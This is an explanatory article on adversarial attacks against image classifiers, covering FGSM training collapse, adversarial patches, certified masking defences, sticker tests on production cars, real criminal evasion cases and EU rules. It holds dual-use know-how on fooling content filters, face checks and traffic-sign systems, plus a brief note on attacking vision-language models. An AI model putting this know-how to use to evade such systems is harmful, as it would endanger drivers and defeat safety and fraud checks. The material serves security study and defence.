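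### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept working on one-step training, which they call fast adversarial training, because it takes much less computation than running an iterative attack on every batch. Its main problem is a sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network loses almost all its resistance to iterative attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training.

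Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this failure in detail in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, at an ε of 8. Within one epoch (one pass through the training images), accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often, which showed that the collapse itself took only about 75 batches. Between two saved versions 100 batches apart, the following happened:

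- Accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%.
- Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%.
- The similarity between the direction of the training attack and that of a ten-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

By the end, the attack used in training no longer changed images in a useful direction, so the network was in effect learning from harmless images. Even a three-step attack gave a misleading result, as accuracy against it rose to 86% after the collapse.

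The training objective does not correct the failure. As Pan moved the weights gradually from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Because the loss is almost the same for both networks, minimizing it does not lead training back to the robust one.

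In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) looked at the loss surface of a collapsed network they had trained at an ε of 8. They tested it with FGSM at many other values of ε. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2 but stayed high at 6, so a smaller change fooled it more often than a larger one. The network had learned to resist steps of particular lengths, much as Kurakin and colleagues had seen with a fixed ε.

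In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the failure to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that the collapsed network processes the attack's noise along a separate internal pathway and treats it as a trigger for the correct label. Catastrophic overfitting would then be closely related to label leaking. The three accounts are compatible because they describe different things (the weights, the loss surface and the internal pathways), but researchers have not settled on a single cause.

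### How well the fixes work

Dozens of papers propose ways to prevent the collapse, often with different networks and training data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than 20 methods under the same conditions. They used small networks, such as ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and no additional images. Their main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks that needs no tuning by the tester. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at an ε of 8:

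| Training attack | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM from a random starting point (FGSM-RS) | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with stronger random noise (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT (penalises changes in the output) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
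| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

The best one-step methods come within half a point of the best PGD result in less than half the time. The 37.3% for plain FGSM comes from before any collapse, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against a ten-step attack on held-out images. Someone who trained to the end could get a network with almost no robustness.

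Some fixes are also unreliable. FGSM-RS varied by about 5 points between runs, and ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points. NuAT was one of the best methods on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, it reached only 14.4%, compared with 26.6% for LIET.

Teymourian and colleagues found an even larger gap on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 1.9% and their own method, SORA, scored 35.5%. SORA estimates how sharply the loss surface curves and takes shorter steps where the curve is sharp. The estimate requires almost no extra computation because it uses gradients that training already computes. SORA nearly always used the longest step allowed on CIFAR-10, but it kept changing the step length on PathMNIST. A fix tested only on CIFAR-10 may therefore not have been tested under the conditions that cause a collapse.

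Pan undoes the collapse by resetting the network to a running average of its recent weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights themselves. The training program does this whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack after about an hour of training each.

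Four successes are weak evidence, and Pan calculates that they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard also depends on a base method that keeps the average robust. With plain FGSM, the average drifts too, so resetting to it doesn't help. In another run, the network lost its robustness on the test images while its score on the held-out images stayed high, so the guard would not have triggered.

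#### How robust are the best networks?

Even the best networks in this comparison misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. On a 100-label version of ImageNet, SORA was the best of four one-step methods that Teymourian and colleagues list. Its accuracy was 57.3% on ordinary images and 18.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 0.0% under AutoAttack for plain FGSM training.

Other networks have reached higher figures than these. The leading entries in RobustBench use a variety of larger networks, and many have trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. Pan and Yao warn that so much synthetic data can blur the boundary between training and test images and make networks look more robust than they are. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses an ε of 4, half the size used in these experiments, so its ImageNet scores are for an easier task.

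### What passing an FGSM test shows

An FGSM test can show that a network is vulnerable, but passing it shows only that a single step of one particular length didn't fool the network.

Zhao and colleagues provide a striking example. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS and tested both the version that did best against a ten-step attack and the final version, which had collapsed:

| Test | Best version | Final version |
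|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| FGSM | 34.3% | 76.6% |
| Ten-step attack | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 12.6% | 0.0% |

Judged by FGSM and ordinary images, the final version is far better. In fact, it has no measurable resistance to a stronger attack.

A tester can catch some of these failures by running FGSM at several values of ε, since a collapsed network often scores lower at a smaller ε than at a larger one. An iterative attack with enough steps is a better check but can still overstate robustness. In Pan and Yao's comparison, a method called SSAT scored 52.4% under a ten-step attack and 38.3% under AutoAttack.

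### Do networks that resist small changes also resist patches?

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested this with two attacks in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019). One added a pattern to the frames of eyeglasses, covering 6.5% of a face photograph, and the other put stickers on a stop sign. They simulated both attacks on digital images. The face classifier distinguished ten people, and the sticker test used 40 stop signs.

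None of the classifiers trained on PGD attacks did well against the glasses, whether ε was 4, 8 or gradually increased to 32. The best was less than 40% accurate against them, and training had lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points. Against the stickers, an ordinary classifier recognised 25% of the signs, and the best classifier trained on L-infinity attacks recognised 42.5%.

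This is worse than the linear scale from the fifth section suggests. On that scale, a patch covering 6.5% of an image is about as strong as a whole-image attack with an ε of 8.3. One of the face classifiers, trained up to an ε of 16, still had 73.6% accuracy under a 20-step whole-image attack at an ε of 8. Yet networks trained with this gradual schedule did worse against the glasses than the ones that stayed below 40%. Training had limited the effect of changing each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, but a pixel in the glasses can change by up to 255, and a network's response to small changes is a poor guide to its response to larger ones.

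Wu and colleagues also made universal patches like Brown and colleagues'. The table shows the face classifiers' accuracy for four patch sizes. Randomised smoothing, in the third row, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

| Training or defence | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% |
| L-infinity training up to ε = 16 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
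| Randomised smoothing | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% |
| Training on occlusions | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% |

L-infinity training made the face classifier much easier to fool with the smallest patch and helped only against larger ones. On traffic signs it helped at every size, raising accuracy against a 5% patch from 75.9% to 86.9%. L-infinity training therefore sometimes protects against patches too, but developers can't count on it, as the errors that Pintor and colleagues' patches caused in networks trained this way also suggest.

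### Training on patches instead

The last row of the table is Wu and colleagues' own defence. They wanted a training attack that would stand in for glasses, stickers and other objects without copying any of them, so they used a plain rectangle:

1. Slide a grey rectangle across the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position.
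3. Train the network on the result, with the correct label.

Trying every position is slow, so a faster version uses the gradient to shortlist promising positions and tries only those. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face photograph or 5% of a traffic sign.

After this training, the sign classifier recognised 90.5% of the stop signs with stickers, compared with 62.5% for randomised smoothing. It had never trained on those stickers, which consist of several small rectangles. Its accuracy on unaltered signs of all types fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. The faster version of the training limited that loss to about 3 points, and the classifier still recognised 84% of the attacked stop signs. The training protects less against large patches, and one covering 25% of the image reduced the accuracy of the face classifier in the table to 24.2%.

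Wu and colleagues then tested their defence, occlusion training, against a 20-step attack on the whole image and called the defence "largely unhelpful". That is right for faces, where accuracy at an ε of 2 was 39.8% with the defence and 44.0% without it, and accuracy at an ε of 8 was zero either way. It is slightly too harsh for traffic signs, where occlusion training raised accuracy at an ε of 8 from 24.7% to between 39% and 47%, depending on the version. Training on whole-image attacks, which is designed for this kind of attack, raised it much further, to 86.8%.

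Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, let the attack move the patch while optimising it. At each step, the attack tested shifts of two pixels in each direction and kept the most effective position. The patch covered 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image and had to stay near the border so that it couldn't hide the object. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary images.

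Training on optimised patches cut the error rate under the strongest version of the patch attack from 100% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 98.8% to 10.6% on German traffic signs. Training with patches of random colours barely helped on CIFAR-10, where the error rate stayed at 99.9%, so the network has to see optimised patterns. L-infinity training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but patch training didn't, and on CIFAR-10 the error rate on these images fell slightly, from 9.7% to 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from ordinary ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying the ordinary ones.

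Their results also depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in the test. The attack caused errors on 24.4% of the images with 50 steps and three starting points, and on 45.1% with up to 1,000 steps and 33 starting points in total. An attacker with more computing time might raise the figure further, because adversarial training doesn't prove that no better patch exists.

### Defences that failed once attackers knew them

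Other defences try to remove the patch before the image reaches the classifier. Several early ones looked for a suspicious region and painted over it. According to Rao and colleagues, later attacks showed these defences were ineffective. An attacker who knows how a defence finds patches can include that method in the optimisation and search for a pattern that both causes a misclassification and avoids detection.

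Rao and colleagues defeated another defence, which filters the image with a Fourier transform to remove the attack. Their patches still caused errors on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that such defences often fail even against known attacks once the attacker learns how the defence works.

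### How masking can prove that a patch will fail

A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no patch of a given size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position. Much of the recent work builds on PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022. It covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's answers. It works with any classifier without retraining.

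#### Covering every position

The defender assumes a maximum patch size, then chooses masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Covering most of the patch isn't enough, because the remaining pixels could still cause a misclassification.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 covers about 2% of the area. A square mask 96 pixels wide that starts at the left edge covers every horizontal patch position from pixel 0 to pixel 64, and masks starting at pixels 64 and 128 cover the rest. Three masks across and three down make nine, and each hides 18% of the image. Smaller masks hide less of the object, but the defender needs more of them. Masks 64 pixels wide each hide 8% of the image, and the defender needs 36.

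#### Finding the right label

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Classify the image without a mask, then with each mask separately. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that produced a different answer from the unmasked image. Keep it in place and add every other mask in turn.
3. If the answer never changes whichever second mask is added, return it.
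4. If no mask passes this test, return the answer for the unmasked image.

#### Why agreement gives a proof

Suppose the classifier labels a clean photograph "dog" under every possible pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. An attacker then adds a patch, and one of the masks, M, covers it completely. With M applied, the patched and clean photographs are identical, so the classifier labels the patched photograph "dog" and still does so when a second mask is added. The label "dog" therefore passes the test in step 3.

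A wrong label can't pass the second-mask test. Suppose that another mask, N, leaves the patch visible and the classifier labels the image "toaster". When the procedure adds M as the second mask, M covers the patch, and the image is again identical to a clean photograph with the same two masks. The label changes to "dog", so "toaster" fails the test. The masks also can't all produce "toaster" in step 1, because M alone produces "dog". The procedure must therefore return "dog" for every patch that M or one of the other masks can cover.

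Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition with the correct label. Measuring it doesn't require testing actual patches, and the proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence. However, the proof assumes a single patch no larger than the defender expected, so it may not hold for a larger patch or for two patches in different places.

### What the certified figures mean

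*CertMask* compares several certified defences on ImageNet. An undefended ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 84.8% in this comparison. The last three columns give the certified accuracy for three patch sizes:

| Defence and network | Accuracy without a patch | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, best version | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 82% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
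| PatchCleanser, ViT-B/16 | 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| *CertMask*, ViT-B/16 | 84–85% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certifies 89.1% of images and *CertMask* reports 96.4%.

PatchCleanser barely reduces accuracy on unattacked images, and does so far less than PatchGuard, the earlier defence by Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues. But these patches are small, and the table has no results for one that covers 10% of the image, like Brown and colleagues' toaster patch.

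#### A gap in the newest guarantee

The figures for *CertMask* need more caution than the others. *CertMask* uses only one mask at a time and arranges the masks so that a fixed number of them, k, cover any patch. If the classifier's answers disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

As published, this rule doesn't seem to guarantee the correct label, because an attacker can sometimes defeat it by fooling the classifier under fewer masks. Suppose six of 36 masks cover the patch, and the classifier correctly answers "dog" under those six. If the patch makes it answer "toaster" under the other 30, "dog" appears exactly six times and the rule returns it. But if the patch succeeds under only 29 and the classifier answers "dog" under the last one, "dog" appears seven times. No label then appears exactly six times, so the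 rule returns the most common answer, "toaster".

Agreement under single masks supports a weaker guarantee, which Zhou and colleagues use in their 2025 work on detection. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each single mask, then whenever a patch causes a wrong label, the mask that hides the patch will change that label. A system that warns whenever any mask changes the label will catch every such attack, though it may not recover the correct label. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore a safer reference point for label recovery than 75.5%.

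Detection has advanced further than recovery. Zhou and colleagues' detection method, HiCert, also certifies images for which some masks produce a wrong answer, if the classifier's confidence in those answers is low. It issues a warning when confidence is low. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy is 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for an earlier method. Harmless images can trigger warnings too, so a system that uses HiCert needs a safe way to handle them.

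#### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

The proof behind PatchCleanser starts from a clean photograph. In practice, some camera images may contain a patch, and the defence can't detect which ones do.

*MRCert* includes a proof that masking defences of this kind can never certify a patched image that has fooled the underlying classifier. When the mask covers the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean original under the same mask, and it gets the original label. That label differs from the wrong label on the unmasked image, so the condition for a certificate isn't met. The defence may still return the right label, but without a certificate.

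Zhou and colleagues solve this by using up to four masks at once and treating clean and patched images differently. *MRCert* certifies 35.1% of ImageNet images in this stricter sense against a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which covers only 0.5% of a 224-by-224 image. The low rate for such a small patch shows how much harder it is to certify an image of unknown origin.

#### The cost in computation

With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single ones, so checking the full condition for one image takes 666 runs of the classifier. An ordinary image usually takes fewer, because the procedure stops after 37 runs, including the unmasked one, if the predictions under all the single masks agree. Every image still takes at least 37 times as much computation as it would with an undefended classifier.

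The number of mask pairs to check grows with the square of the number of masks, while the work for a method that uses single masks grows only in proportion. *CertMask*'s main efficiency claim rests on this difference, but the total also depends on how many masks a method uses. For a 2% patch, the published settings are masks 48 pixels wide with six covering each position. The paper's formula then gives 1,176 masks, more than the 666 combinations in the example above. Using four masks at once, as *MRCert* sometimes does, could require far more computation, because there are 58,905 ways to choose four masks out of 36.

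None of these proofs applies to FGSM, because whatever a mask leaves visible still contains part of the attack.

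## What do the attacks mean for systems that rely on image classification?

A patch is the more practical threat to a system with a camera, because an attacker can put one in view without touching the system. FGSM is practical mainly against systems that accept image files from users. But stickers that fooled research models mostly failed on production cars. The incident records that researchers have searched contain no confirmed case of a criminal using either attack. Criminals who fooled image-recognition systems used wigs, masks and blurred logos instead.

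### What the attacker has to control

Both attacks need a gradient from the target model or a stand-in. FGSM noise must then reach the classifier nearly as computed, so the attacker has to control the digital file or the whole picture in front of the camera. Once a universal patch is made, the attacker only has to print it and place it in the scene. Guesmi and colleagues consider an attacker who controls only objects in the scene more realistic than one who can edit pixels inside the system.

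An attacker can also tamper with the camera. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) describes transparent films and optical elements placed in front of the lens. A film could change the whole picture, as FGSM does, but it can't adapt to each new image, so the same pattern would have to work across different images. The attacker would also need physical access to the camera.

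| Setting | What an outsider controls | FGSM | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture uploaded to a content filter | The file, until the service processes it | Possible, usually with a stand-in's gradient | Possible, but viewers see it |
| Medical scan | Usually nothing | Needs access to the file | Needs access to the file |
| Road sign seen by a car | The sign's surface | Needs a new print over the whole sign | A sticker is enough |
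| Face seen by a camera | The attacker's own appearance | Impractical | Printed glasses or a similar object |

#### Files that people upload

FGSM is best suited to attacking content filters, because the attacker supplies the whole image file. The filter's weights are normally secret, so the attacker has to make the noise using a different network, and it must still fool the filter. In the ImageNet tests described in the sixth section, FGSM noise made for one network at an ε of 16 caused errors on 12% to 55% of images when used against other networks. Resizing or compressing the uploaded image can weaken the attack further.

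The attacker can instead submit many variants and learn from the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This approach assumes that the system answers every query promptly. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block bulk attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The verdict is delayed and combines the results of several layers. A rejected spammer therefore learns little about which model to fool.

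A patch also works on an uploaded image file. Covering a tenth of the picture would ruin a subtle forgery, but someone who only wants to get a banned picture past a filter might accept a patch that visible.

Medical scans are also digital files, but outsiders can rarely edit them. The medical-image study in the sixth section found that FGSM noise fooled unseen models about 80% of the time, so the noise could do damage once added to a scan. However, someone who can edit a hospital's images could also swap two patients' scans, which doesn't require computing gradients. The attack makes more sense for someone who is authorized to submit scans and gains from a wrong reading, such as a fraudulent clinic billing an insurer.

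#### Faces in front of a camera

In face recognition, the attacker controls a small but useful part of the picture. Vassilev and colleagues cite an early attack in which Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that worked like a patch, making a face-recognition system either miss the wearer or mistake them for somebody else. If a service checks identity from an uploaded photograph instead of a live camera, the attacker can also edit the file, which makes FGSM possible.

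### Stickers against four production cars

Road signs have been the usual example of a physical attack since Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attacks. Nearly all the evidence came from research models until *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on commercial cars. Traffic-sign systems use object detectors, which have to find a sign as well as label it, so these results don't measure attacks on plain classifiers. Detectors are generally harder to fool because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the attack has to work in many candidate boxes of different sizes.

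Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling US brands. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both.

The stickers were meant to hide a sign from the car. Wang and colleagues chose three published methods that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 and the later SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with help from the original researchers. They optimised each method separately on two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six versions of the attack. They then drove towards the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. They tested each version on five pairs of car and sign, and ran each of the 30 combinations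 three times.

| Car and sign | Does the car remember signs? | Attack versions that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models. FTE had previously fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

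The two exceptions, RP2 made with Faster R-CNN and SIB made with YOLO v5, each hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. In the original papers, RP2 had transferred less than a fifth of the time and SIB less than half. A sticker optimised on a public model can therefore disable the stop-sign function of a commercially available car, even if it has no effect on another car. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer.

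With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail every run in one case out of eight, so some combinations with no successful attacks may be partly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that share counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands, so the figure seems more like an upper limit than a minimum.

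#### Why memory protects real signs and helps fake ones

Part of the gap between 6.67% and 51.6% comes from how the cars use their detections. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign because they had stored its type and position, which they kept until they passed the spot.

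Suppose the approach to a sign gives a car m separate chances to detect and store it, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability x. To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed every time, which has the probability

xᵐ

To fake a sign, one success is enough:

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the classifier on each video frame, and the system reacts if it detects an object in any of five frames. An attack that hides an object must succeed on all five frames, so it works about 3% of the time. An attack that fakes an object has to succeed on only one, so it works about 97% of the time. An evaluation that averages over frames would give both attacks a success rate of 50%.

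Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to rescore the three hiding attacks on research detectors, in the white-box setting:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where a car that remembers detected signs would store it. On six unseen research detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% when measured per frame and 12.6% when measured over the whole approach. The second figure is much closer to the result on the cars, so much of the apparent gap between research and practice comes from how success is defined.

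The formula treats the chances as independent, but a sticker that works at 12 metres will probably also work at 11. This makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to fake one than the formula predicts. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but only 4.5 seconds at 25, so the slow test gave the cars many more opportunities to see the sign than normal driving would. Memory can't explain every failure, because all six attacks also failed on car 1, which has no memory.

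By the same reasoning, fake signs are the greater worry. Wang and colleagues estimate that, against a research detector it wasn't developed on, SIB's hiding attack succeeds on 12.4% of approaches to a sign and its faking attack on 64.2%, although the hiding attack did better per frame. They didn't test fake signs on the four cars, so their work doesn't show whether the higher figure would hold there.

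*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that patches were far harder to make work against overhead cameras than in earlier tests. It similarly concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated".

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, now do many tasks that once needed a dedicated classifier. Neither attack depends on a fixed list of labels, so an attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient of a given answer's probability and use it for either attack. The 2025 X-Transfer work adapted patches to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

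Evidence is mixed on how well models that combine images and text resist attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that found some added resilience in these models, and other work in which attacks on the image and text together succeeded. As of March 2025, they listed testing these models against evasion attacks as an open challenge.

The ImageNet success rates in earlier sections don't carry over to models that answer questions about images in free text. Such answers have no top-1 error, so a tester has to decide whether "a small dog" instead of "a beagle" counts as a successful attack. Developers of the strongest commercial models also keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to transfer an attack built on another model or develop one by querying the target. But users can ask these models about anything in an image, so an attacker may be able to do more than swap one label for another.

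### Confirmed attacks outside research

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. The database includes a report on altered road signs, but that report describes an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues. Research surveys can blur the distinction between experiments and real incidents. Guesmi and colleagues write that attacks have "manifested in real-world scenarios", but their example is a printed image that fools a classifier.

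Vassilev and colleagues list real evasion attacks by criminals. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face check that several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of other people. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Like an adversarial patch, a wig changes a large part of the picture with no limit on how much each pixel can change, but nobody optimised the wigs against a model.

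The other case comes from a company that sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate a well-known brand to steal passwords. The detector judges pages by their appearance. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, its results were uncertain for roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022 (4,600 in Vassilev and colleagues' retelling), and these went to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial pages among them. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the pages showed signs of optimisation.

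Optimised patterns related to the adversarial patch appeared in public demonstrations in 2026. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, reports on patterns for clothing and car wraps by the security researcher Bill Swearingen, which can hinder some surveillance algorithms. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a whole car covered in a pattern meant to confuse Flock's roadside cameras. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, watched a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert confuse another camera system. These demonstrations show that people outside universities can now make and wear such patterns, but they aren't evidence of a crime.

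The record is limited. Apruzzese and colleagues' search dates from 2022, and incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported. Military use would rarely appear in them, and a victim would be unlikely to notice faint noise in an uploaded file. Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Do real attackers need gradients?

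Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least time and money, and that simple tricks are usually enough. That would also explain why companies haven't made defences against adversarial examples a priority. A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors gives their argument some support. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of web pages. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so counting queries, as most research does, doesn't measure the time people spend. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three reported any cost in money.

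Researchers also tend to study a model on its own. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that in practice a model is one part of a larger system, as the cars' memory for signs illustrates. On this view, the limit on ε that defines FGSM matters to few attackers. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign wants the car to miss the sign, and may not mind if drivers notice the sticker.

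Many attackers do have to fool a person as well as a machine. A phishing page that gets past the filter still fails if the victim recognises it as fake. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots of genuine and phishing pages to 470 people. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw pages altered to evade a detector, including some of the 100 that phishers had actually used. People spotted the phishers' evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the blurred logos and background patterns meant to evade the detector also made the pages less convincing to people.

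But the same study also shows that an attacker can be inconspicuous without being mathematically subtle. Yuan and colleagues made four kinds of altered page themselves. Added typos gave a page away, but the other three changes, such as a new background image, deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. A background image changes far more pixels than a typo. What people notice depends on where they look, which neither ε nor patch size captures. (The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people at home, and the detector that these pages evaded read the page's code instead of its image.)

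The evidence from the phishing company is also limited, because Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A well-optimised attack can produce a wrong answer with high confidence, as FGSM did with the panda picture, and a page that did so would never have reached the analysts. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks work, but not how often attackers use better ones.

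If a company blocks the easy tricks, attackers have more reason to use the next easiest method, and published code keeps making that method easier. Attackers haven't needed gradients so far because easier methods have worked, but this is no assurance for a system that has already blocked those methods.

Faint noise is also worth studying even if no one uses it in an attack, because a classifier that changes its answer after a shift of one grey level has learned something different from what its makers intended. That is a sound reason to use FGSM as a test, but the test reveals little about the risk to a particular product. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates this motive from concern about attackers and criticizes many papers on imperceptible changes for never stating which one motivates the work.

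### What official texts ask for

The NIST taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, lists adversarial training, certified methods such as randomised smoothing, and formal verification as the most promising protections, but notes that each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. It also recommends that developers test defences against strong attacks designed to defeat them. It doesn't specify how much risk to accept, since that depends on the application.

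Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. That wording covers both FGSM noise and adversarial patches.

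Article 15 sets no ε, no patch size and no minimum accuracy under attack. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article leaves the method of measurement to be settled by benchmarks, which the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the gap between the legal terms and machine-learning research to help those who write the standards. The choice of test will matter a great deal, because a network that has suffered catastrophic overfitting could pass a test based on FGSM, and one that resists every change within an ε of 8 could still be fooled by a sticker.

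*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A classifier built into a regulated product counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
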